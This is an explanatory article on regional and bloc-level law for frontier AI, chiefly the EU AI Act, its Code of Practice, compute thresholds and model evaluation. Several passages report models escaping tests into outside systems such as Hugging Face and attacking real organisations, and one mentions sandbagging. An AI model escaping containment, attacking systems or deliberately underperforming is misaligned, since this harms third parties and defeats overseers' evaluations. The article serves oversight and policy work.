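# Regional and bloc-level binding agreements on frontier AI standards

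## What a regional binding agreement on frontier AI is

A regional binding agreement on frontier AI is a set of legal rules shared by a group of states. The rules govern how developers test the most capable AI models, on what terms they release them, and what they must report when something goes wrong. The European Union has had such rules since August 2025, as one chapter of a much wider law, the AI Act. Several governments proposed broader arrangements during 2026, but none had become law by December.

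### Models, blocs and parties

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the model can write, program, analyse documents and do many other kinds of task. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so a model at the frontier in 2024 may be unremarkable two years later. Legislators cannot easily attach a duty to a group of models that keeps changing, so EU law uses a legal category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which overlaps with the frontier but does not match it exactly.

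The developer is the company or body that trains a model and makes it available. EU law uses the broader term "provider". The amended text of the Act, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also counts a body as a provider if it has someone else develop a model and then markets it under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model.

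A bloc is a group of states acting under common rules. Its members may be neighbours, as in the EU or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), or far apart. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, lets countries on other continents join its treaties. A party is a state or organisation that has consented to be legally bound by an agreement. The EU can itself be a party, alongside or instead of its members.

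### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or policing, but one chapter puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most other regulators had issued. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to use its powers to investigate and fine these developers. Developers of models already on the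 market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

### Binding and enforceable

A rule is binding if it creates a legal duty, and enforceable if someone has the power to impose consequences on whoever breaks it. The AI Act's timetable shows the difference between the two terms, which people often use interchangeably.

The duties on general-purpose models have been both binding and enforceable since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

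In the preceding twelve months, the same duties were binding but not enforceable. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* reproduces the original timetable, which applied the chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", the article on fines. A developer that ignored its duties that year broke the law but faced no penalty from the Commission. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, worked informally with developers to help them comply, but it could not compel them to hand over documents.

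The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is neither binding nor enforceable. In the accord, the companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" put controls and audits in place. A former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike both words from a real contract, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a commitment. The accord also carries no penalties, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes.

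Strictly speaking, a rule cannot be enforceable without being binding, because there can be no penalty without a duty to breach. The AI Act as amended in 2026 comes close to an exception. The AI Office may send a company a "simple request" for information about certain AI systems. The company need not answer, but the AI Office can fine it for a misleading answer.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models are short and abstract. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills them out with concrete commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

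A developer of a model with systemic risk can show that it meets its duties in three ways. It can comply with a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Compliance gives the developer a "presumption of conformity", meaning the regulator presumes that it meets the duties that the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, the developer can rely on the Code. Instead of using either, it can submit its own "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission for assessment.

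The Code is weaker than a standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states in its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the Code therefore has a recognised way of arguing that it complies with the law, but the Commission may still reject that argument. Departing from the Code does not in itself break the law, though the developer must then find other evidence that it complies.

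Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. The Omnibus removed that power, though older copies of the Act and much commentary on it still mention it. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. However, if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, the Commission can still set common rules for carrying out the duties, and those would bind everyone.

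### Four legal forms

A group of states that wants common rules on frontier models can choose among at least four kinds of legal instrument. These differ most in how many steps are needed before the agreed text applies to developers.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who acts on a breach | How the text changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional law that applies directly to companies | Developers that offer models in the bloc, wherever they have their seat | A common regulator | The bloc's legislature amends it for all members at once |
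| Treaty that each state ratifies and carries out | The ratifying states; developers only through national law | National authorities against developers; other parties against a state | The parties negotiate an amendment, and each decides whether to accept it |
| Chapter in a trade or digital-economy agreement | The states | One government complains about another, often before an arbitration panel | The governments renegotiate |
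| Parallel national laws with a recognition pact | Developers under each national law; states under the pact | Each national regulator; a state can stop accepting a partner's tests | Each parliament amends its own law; the pact needs joint consent |

The AI Act belongs to the first kind. Under *Article 113* it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so developers must comply without any national parliament having to pass a law. It applies to a California company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market just as it does to a Paris company. The Commission proposes amendments, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, adopt them, and they too apply directly. For the Omnibus amendment, the EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026, the legislators signed the text on 8 July,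 and it took effect in every member state on 27 July. The Commission can change some technical matters alone by "delegated act", including the criteria that decide which models carry systemic risk. Parliament and Council then have three months, extendable by another three, to object. These procedures make the law fairly quick to adapt, but a government that loses the vote in the Council is still bound by the result.

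A treaty takes longer to reach developers. Signing it doesn't by itself bind a state to its obligations. The state must also ratify it, and the treaty enters into force only after enough states have done so. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* reported at the signing of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states. Each party must then ensure that its own law fulfills its treaty obligations. If one party legislates weakly, developers there face weak rules, and any complaint by the other parties is against its government. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise, so old and new versions can be in force at the same time.

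Unlike many treaties, trade agreements have a working procedure for disputes. A government that believes its partner has broken a promise can usually take the matter to a panel, and if it wins and the partner does not comply, it may withdraw trade benefits of equal value. This hurts exporters in general and may never affect the developer whose model caused the problem. Negotiators have also kept the AI provisions soft so far. In the 2020 Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, Singapore, Chile and New Zealand promised only to "endeavour" to promote governance frameworks for AI, a commitment that is binding in form but leaves very little to enforce.

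Under a recognition pact, each state writes its own law, and the parties agree only on whose tests they will accept. If Japan and the United Kingdom each required an evaluation before release, for example, a pact could let a report from the Japanese AI safety institute satisfy British law, and vice versa. The EU's AI Act already does something like this on a small scale. Member states run "regulatory sandboxes", supervised environments in which companies try out AI systems, and participation in one country's sandbox must carry the same legal effects in all the others. A recognition pact would suit governments that want to cooperate without adopting each other's approach. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took roughly that position in November 2026, when, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), she stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.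 The weakness of such a pact is that every partner ends up relying on the least demanding tester in the group.

Only the first of these forms has produced rules specific to frontier models that apply today. No other bloc appears to have had such rules in force by December 2026. The Council of Europe convention is binding in form, but it covers AI systems in general. The international declarations of 2026 on frontier models created no legal duties. The ten-country declaration in News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) covers supply chains, energy and logistics, not how developers test or release models.

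### Why states might choose a regional form

A government acting alone can move at its own pace and fit the law to its own institutions, but it can offer developers only its own market and draw only on its own experts. For a small or middle-sized country, both may be too little, because a developer can do without its customers and few governments employ people who can test a frontier model properly.

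The AI Act gives some evidence for pooling expertise. Its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI depend largely on authorities that each member state has to set up. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the legislators postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, citing, among other reasons, late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities. The duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises centrally, kept their dates. The comparison is imperfect, because developers of general-purpose models had the Code to work from while the high-risk rules were waiting for standards. Still, the legislators seem to have concluded that pooling helps, since the Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole competence over most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

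The other argument for acting together is that harm crosses borders. Customers and attackers almost anywhere can use a model trained in one country. According to PYMNTS, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026, and some of the targeted organisations never noticed. A national law that covers only domestic developers does not protect a hospital or bank from an attack by a foreign model.

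In return, a state gives up some freedom to set stricter, looser or otherwise different rules. It gives up the most under direct regional law and the least under a recognition pact. Even under the EU's AI Act, member states keep their powers over national security, and the Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

A global treaty would reach further than any bloc's agreement, but more governments would have to agree on it, which can weaken its terms. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes a trade-off between depth (how precise the duties are) and breadth (how many states will accept them). In the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations, the Commission and many EU governments put breadth first. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed for flexibility,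 above all on duties for private companies. The final text sets out principles and exempts most private-sector activity, which leaves a large gap for frontier AI because private companies build most of the models. The Europeans could accept this because the AI Act was going to impose detailed duties on companies in their own market anyway.

The number of parties is only part of the explanation, though. American negotiators had no comprehensive domestic law to build on, and a reluctant government as influential as the United States could weaken an agreement among five states as easily as one among fifty.

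The main drawback of a regional agreement, compared with a global treaty, is that it does not bind countries outside the bloc. When 22 leaders called for common standards on frontier AI in September 2026, the signatories listed in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) did not include the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. A bloc without those two countries can set terms for the models that reach its market, but not for a model that an American or Chinese company trains at home and never offers in the bloc.

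## Which models and activities are covered

An agreement must define which models it covers and which developer activities trigger its duties. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on the computing power used to train a model and on whether the developer offers it in the EU.

### Tests for a model

Legislators have used or proposed at least five tests, often in combination.

| Test | Example | When the answer is available | Main weakness |
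|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | Before training starts | Ignores efficiency gains and computing at the time of use |
| Measured capability | Benchmark results that the European Commission may consider | After at least part of the training | Somebody has to test the model to learn whether the rules apply to it |
| Developer revenue | $500 million a year in California | After each financial year | Misses a new company with rich investors and no sales, or a state laboratory |
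| Number of users | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | After release | Misses a dangerous model with few users |
| Designation by an authority | The Commission's power under the AI Act | Whenever the authority decides | Depends on what the authority knows and on its willingness to act |

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and it then counts as a model with systemic risk.

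Capability would be the more direct test, since it is what makes a model dangerous. But governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Compute can be measured much earlier. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the Act's recitals, which assume that developers allocate computing resources in advance and so know beforehand that they will meet the threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. A compute test also spares small developers, because only a few companies can pay for training on this scale.

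The EU figure only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer above it can argue that its model poses no such risk, but the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the figure. The criteria in *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. The figure of 10,000 business users is a measure of reach. The developer's revenue is not part of the EU's test.

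American states have set higher compute thresholds. California's S.B. 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, a figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a decree, which also sets it at 10²⁶. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any current US state law.

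Unlike the EU's threshold, California's is part of the legal definition, so S.B. 53 does not cover a model at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable it is, and no official can designate it. The EU regulator has more discretion, which leaves developers less certain about whether their models are covered.

### A worked example

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

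Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then works back through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

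For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

These inputs are close to those of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024. The result is 3.6 times the EU threshold but about a third of the S.B. 53 threshold of 10²⁶. The developer would presumptively have all the EU's systemic-risk duties, but S.B. 53 would not apply to the model. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶. OpenAI's GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, also falls between the two thresholds.

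The formula is approximate. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count in the calculation. The formula also leaves out later training stages in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. For a model near a threshold, the counting method can determine whether the law applies.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

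Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every year, then after two years a developer could match the model in the example with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU line. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the computation.

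Thresholds based on training compute also don't count the computing done when a model is used. A model can work through a question at length before answering, or produce several answers and choose the best. This can improve the results considerably without adding to the training total. Two models on the same side of a threshold may therefore differ widely in what they can do, depending on how much computing power their users run them with.

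A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. Belfield thought a training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, 20,000 times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If developers approach that scale, models just above the EU threshold will be far from the frontier. Raising the threshold would exempt them, but it would also exempt more of the small, efficient models that are dangerous despite being trained with relatively little compute.

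This is a good reason to use compute only as a first filter. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposed in *AI risk thresholds* that governments agree on interim thresholds combining compute with particular capabilities, including self-replication and helping to synthesise biological agents. The EU's power to designate models serves a similar purpose, provided the Commission learns of a small but dangerous model in time.

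### Which act triggers the duties

A bloc can attach duties to training a model, testing it, using it internally or offering it to customers. Duties that apply early, such as at training, give the regulator time to act before anything goes wrong, but they are hard to apply to a foreign company that trains its models outside the bloc.

The AI Act applies to developers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the Union. Their duties cover the model's whole life, and Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that the Commission counts this from the large pre-training run. A developer that plans to sell in Europe therefore has to consider systemic risk while it is still training. It is much less clear how the Act applies to a developer that keeps its model in-house.

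The most capable models are often available only to their developer's staff. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act covers many of them. The Act applies when a provider puts an AI system (a model plus the software around it) "into service", which includes supplying the system for the provider's "own use in the Union". Recital 97 adds that if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. On this reading, a developer that gives its engineers in Dublin an unreleased coding agent triggers the Act's duties for the underlying model. Pistillo also points out that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

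This argument has weaknesses. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot replace it. Recital 97 also exempts models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights, although under the same recital models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. An engineer in San Francisco is also not using the system in the Union, so the developer might avoid the duties by keeping the model at its American offices. Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, accepts that the question is open. California avoided this question by writing "internal use" into S.B. 53.

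### The dispute over models under test

Legal uncertainty about unreleased models became a practical problem in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI, a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Anthropic and Google reported similar accidents.

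The Commission maintained that its existing law was sufficient. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that developers' obligations apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model". *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, disagreed and argued that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied that the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market.

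In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the rules. A Commission official gave Euronews a more careful version of the Commission's position. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing the Euronews report, quotes the official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official considered the Act enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

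Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less categorical. He told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around when a product reaches the market, and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

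On the wording alone, the lawyers have the stronger argument. Article 2(8), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, excludes research, testing and development activity before a model is on the market or in service. Having an "impact on the EU market" is not the same as placing a model on that market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial to gather data, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

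The Commission has a stronger case in two situations. If the model was already on sale when the accident happened, the exclusion does not protect the developer in the same way. If the developer releases the model later, the AI Office can ask whether it managed the model's risks properly during development, since the duties start with the training run. The hardest case is a research model that never leaves the company, which is the kind OpenAI described. By mid-October the Commission had announced no finding against either company. If it does penalise one of them, the EU's courts may have to settle the dispute. Another bloc could avoid such a dispute by stating in its agreement that the duties also apply when a model under development affects computer systems in a member state.

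### Exemptions

The AI Act exempts AI systems only if they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells a model to both the public and a defence ministry, the public version is still covered. Other blocs would probably need a similar exemption, because few governments will open their military systems to foreign inspectors, but the exemption leaves some potentially dangerous systems without common rules.

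Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer has specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act does not define scientific research, which matters a great deal when companies use AI to build better AI. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include trials in full-scale production. By analogy, a model that improves its developer's next commercial product in a large data centre would not qualify for the exemption. But the EU's data protection law supports a broader reading, because under one of its recitals scientific research should be interpreted broadly and can include technological development and privately funded work. Neither law determines what the phrase means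 in the AI Act.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are exempt from only some duties. If they publish a model under a free and open-source licence, they need not prepare some of the technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Arnold & Porter notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the example would therefore have the full set of duties even if it released the model under such a licence. This limit is sensible because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

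### Keeping the text up to date

A compute threshold may need revision every year or two, while the definition of the agreement's scope should change less often. The legislator can choose a different procedure for revising each.

Formal amendment can change any part of the rules, but it is slow. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading*, 2026), and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Eight months is quick for the EU, and legislators faced an August deadline. California's threshold is also set by statute, so the legislature must vote to change it, although under S.B. 53 a state department reviews the definitions every year and recommends updates.

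Delegated acts, which the Commission adopts unless Parliament or the Council objects, are better suited to technical figures. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the compute thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The power extends no further, so the Commission could raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ or add a capability benchmark, but rewriting the exclusion for testing would take a formal amendment.

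A group of states without a common executive could borrow from maritime law. Under the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, most technical amendments take effect by tacit acceptance. Once the parties' representatives adopt an amendment, it enters into force on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects in time does not have to follow the amendment. The drafters chose this method because amendments to the 1960 convention had stalled waiting for governments to accept them.

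The maritime procedure normally takes at least eighteen months, with a year for objections and another six months before entry into force. That is a long time to wait for a change to a compute threshold, but a bloc could shorten both periods. It would also have to decide whether to copy the weighting by tonnage. If votes depended on each state's share of frontier developers or data centres, one or two governments could block every update, and their companies would often have the most to lose from the change.

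## Common evaluation of models

Once an agreement settles which models it covers, someone has to evaluate them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, testers might ask a model to break into a simulated company network, or try to get it to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. States that want to act together on the results have to agree on who runs the tests, how they are run, and who sees the findings.

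### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The Act doesn't oblige developers to use outside testers, and recital 114 allows either internal or independent external testing.

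The Code of Practice goes further. Its first draft, according to The Decoder, asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office and outside evaluators. Industry representatives resisted. The think tank interface's *Position Statement*, which argued for keeping mandatory third-party assessment, describes it as arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting process. The European Commission's final text (2025) requires independent external evaluators, with two exceptions.

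A developer needs no outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would make it materially riskier. The new model must also score no higher on quick benchmark tests, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The reference can be a model that went through the Code's full risk assessment or one that was on the market before the Code came out, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A developer can therefore skip outside evaluation of a new model by comparing it with an older one that no outsider ever tested. A true frontier model should rarely qualify for this exemption, since it normally outscores its predecessors.

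The other exception applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. The developer must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. In both cases the developer makes the initial judgement and must justify it to the AI Office.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also test a model if a developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It does not test every model before release. Its first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026, included questions about developers' independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation, according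 to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### An evaluation from start to finish

A bloc agreement that requires testing of new models before release should generally put rights, duties and deadlines into law and leave testing methods to technical guidance, because methods can go out of date within months.

Evaluation begins when the developer notifies the authority. Under the EU's Code, the developer must give the AI Office a Model Report, covering the model's risks and test results, by the time it places the model on the market. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit an interim version by then and the rest up to 15 business days later. This is too late for a regulator to run its own tests before customers start using the model. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. With time to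 prepare beforehand and for the developer to reply afterwards, a bloc would probably need notice about two months before release. The law has to set this period and name the authority that receives the notice, while guidance can specify the form.

Next, the testers need access to the model. An ordinary programming interface lets them send it questions and read its answers, but if it fails a dangerous task, they may not know whether it lacked the ability or a safety filter stopped it. Under the Code, developers should therefore give evaluators, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand much more in its own evaluations, including source code, the model's parameters and every level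 of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that it cannot see the test questions and train the model on them. Another bloc would need similar rights in law, with a deadline and a penalty for refusal. That law could leave the technical details to each request, as the EU regulation does.

Testing a capable model can cause harm. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, also listed independent evaluators among the organisations that had lost control of AI agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. An agreement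 should therefore make both company and government testers legally responsible for containing the models they test, while guidance can describe how to isolate a test network.

The testers then choose their tests. The law should name the risks to investigate, as the Code does with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It should leave out particular benchmarks, because developers learn to do well on them and researchers find flaws in them. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper, described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that single-question tests may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model might refuse a harmful request at first and comply after the user rephrases it several times.

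But leaving methods open gives developers considerable influence over the outcome. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. A bloc could go further and let its authority add its own tests.

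Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, often takes the most work. A model that fails a task in a plain chat window may succeed with software tools, more computing time or additional training. The Code requires developers to match the effort relevant attackers could make and the tools ordinary users will have. They must also reduce the risk of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. An agreement can make this level of effort a legal duty and require adequate budgets for it. Guidance would cover the tools, prompts and computing time to use.

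An evaluation report should let someone else check its conclusions. The Code requires developers to describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples show what a test looked like but are unlikely to reveal occasional misconduct. If a model cheats in one run out of twenty, there is a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) that none of the five samples will show it. The AI Office can ask for more samples. A bloc's law should give its regulator the same right and require developers to report unfavourable results. Templates for the report should go in guidance rather than in the law.

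After the report, the developer needs a chance to reply, because it may have spotted a technical error or a trade secret in the text. The implementing regulation allows at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings in proceedings that can lead to a fine, but this does not apply to ordinary test reports. For those, a bloc could set a shorter period in law and state that the developer may correct facts and protect secrets but cannot veto conclusions. Guidance can cover when to repeat a test if the two sides disagree about the result.

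Finally, the authority shares the result with the other parties. Every member needs to know the conclusion, the model version and the main limitations of the tests, but few need details such as the prompts that made the model describe a nerve agent. The law should specify who receives which information, what they may use it for and the penalty for a leak. Its rules on release must also set out what happens after a bad result.

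### Who should run the tests

The agreement could assign model evaluation to the developer, an officially accredited private evaluator, a network of national institutes or a joint institute of the bloc.

| Tester | Independence | Skill | Speed | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low, since it wants to sell the model | High, with the best knowledge of the model | Fast, can test during training | Strong, as nothing need leave the company |
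| Accredited private evaluator | Depends on who pays and who controls publication | High in a few specialist organisations | Fast if access is good | Depends on contracts and security checks |
| Network of national institutes | Good towards developers, weaker towards governments | Uneven between countries | Slow if all must agree, faster if they divide the work | More difficult, with several sites and legal systems |
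| Joint bloc institute | Good towards developers and single members | Potentially high, but needs scarce staff | Slow to set up, then fairly fast | One set of rules, but one valuable target for spies |

Developers will always do some of the testing, because they need to find problems while they can still change the model. But if they do all of it, outsiders see only the results that developers choose to publish. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published, model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately, but foreign regulators cannot use results they haven't seen.

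Private evaluators often depend on the companies whose models they test. METR, an American non-profit, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it the raw chain of thought and a version of the model without the usual safeguards, which is good access for an outside evaluator. However, METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR stated that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

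Accreditation could remove that right to block publication and set rules on conflicts of interest. When the European Commission appoints experts for its own evaluations, it looks at their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. An outright ban on such contracts would exclude many of the most experienced testers, who learned the work by doing it for developers. Having developers pay into a common fund and the regulator assign the evaluator would help, because no tester would have to please a client. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

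National institutes can lack a right of access to models. The UK's AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September 2026 that the two companies might withhold new models from AISI. The White House had reportedly asked them to do so until the US had completed its own review. AISI also wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he conceded, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".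 Smaller countries acting alone will probably have more trouble getting access, since even a skilled institute in a large market can face this difficulty.

Many governments also lack testers. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. A bloc of such countries would do better to hire one good testing team than to have each member build a small one.

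The AI Office is the closest equivalent to a joint bloc institute, although it regulates models as well as testing them. It can draw on a standing list of experts or appoint members of the scientific panel. The panel is still new and first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, Martino Lena reports, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on such "embedded" evaluations. Embedded testers can see more and need to take less confidential information off-site. They may also grow close to the laboratories' staff, so the institute should rotate them and pay their salaries itself.

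No one kind of tester does well on everything, so a bloc should combine them. Developers could run the full set of tests, accredited evaluators could repeat those for the most serious risks, and a joint institute could check a sample and investigate doubtful cases. This would cost more than relying on developers alone, but it would avoid making one small public institute responsible for every release.

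### Why equal tests give unequal answers

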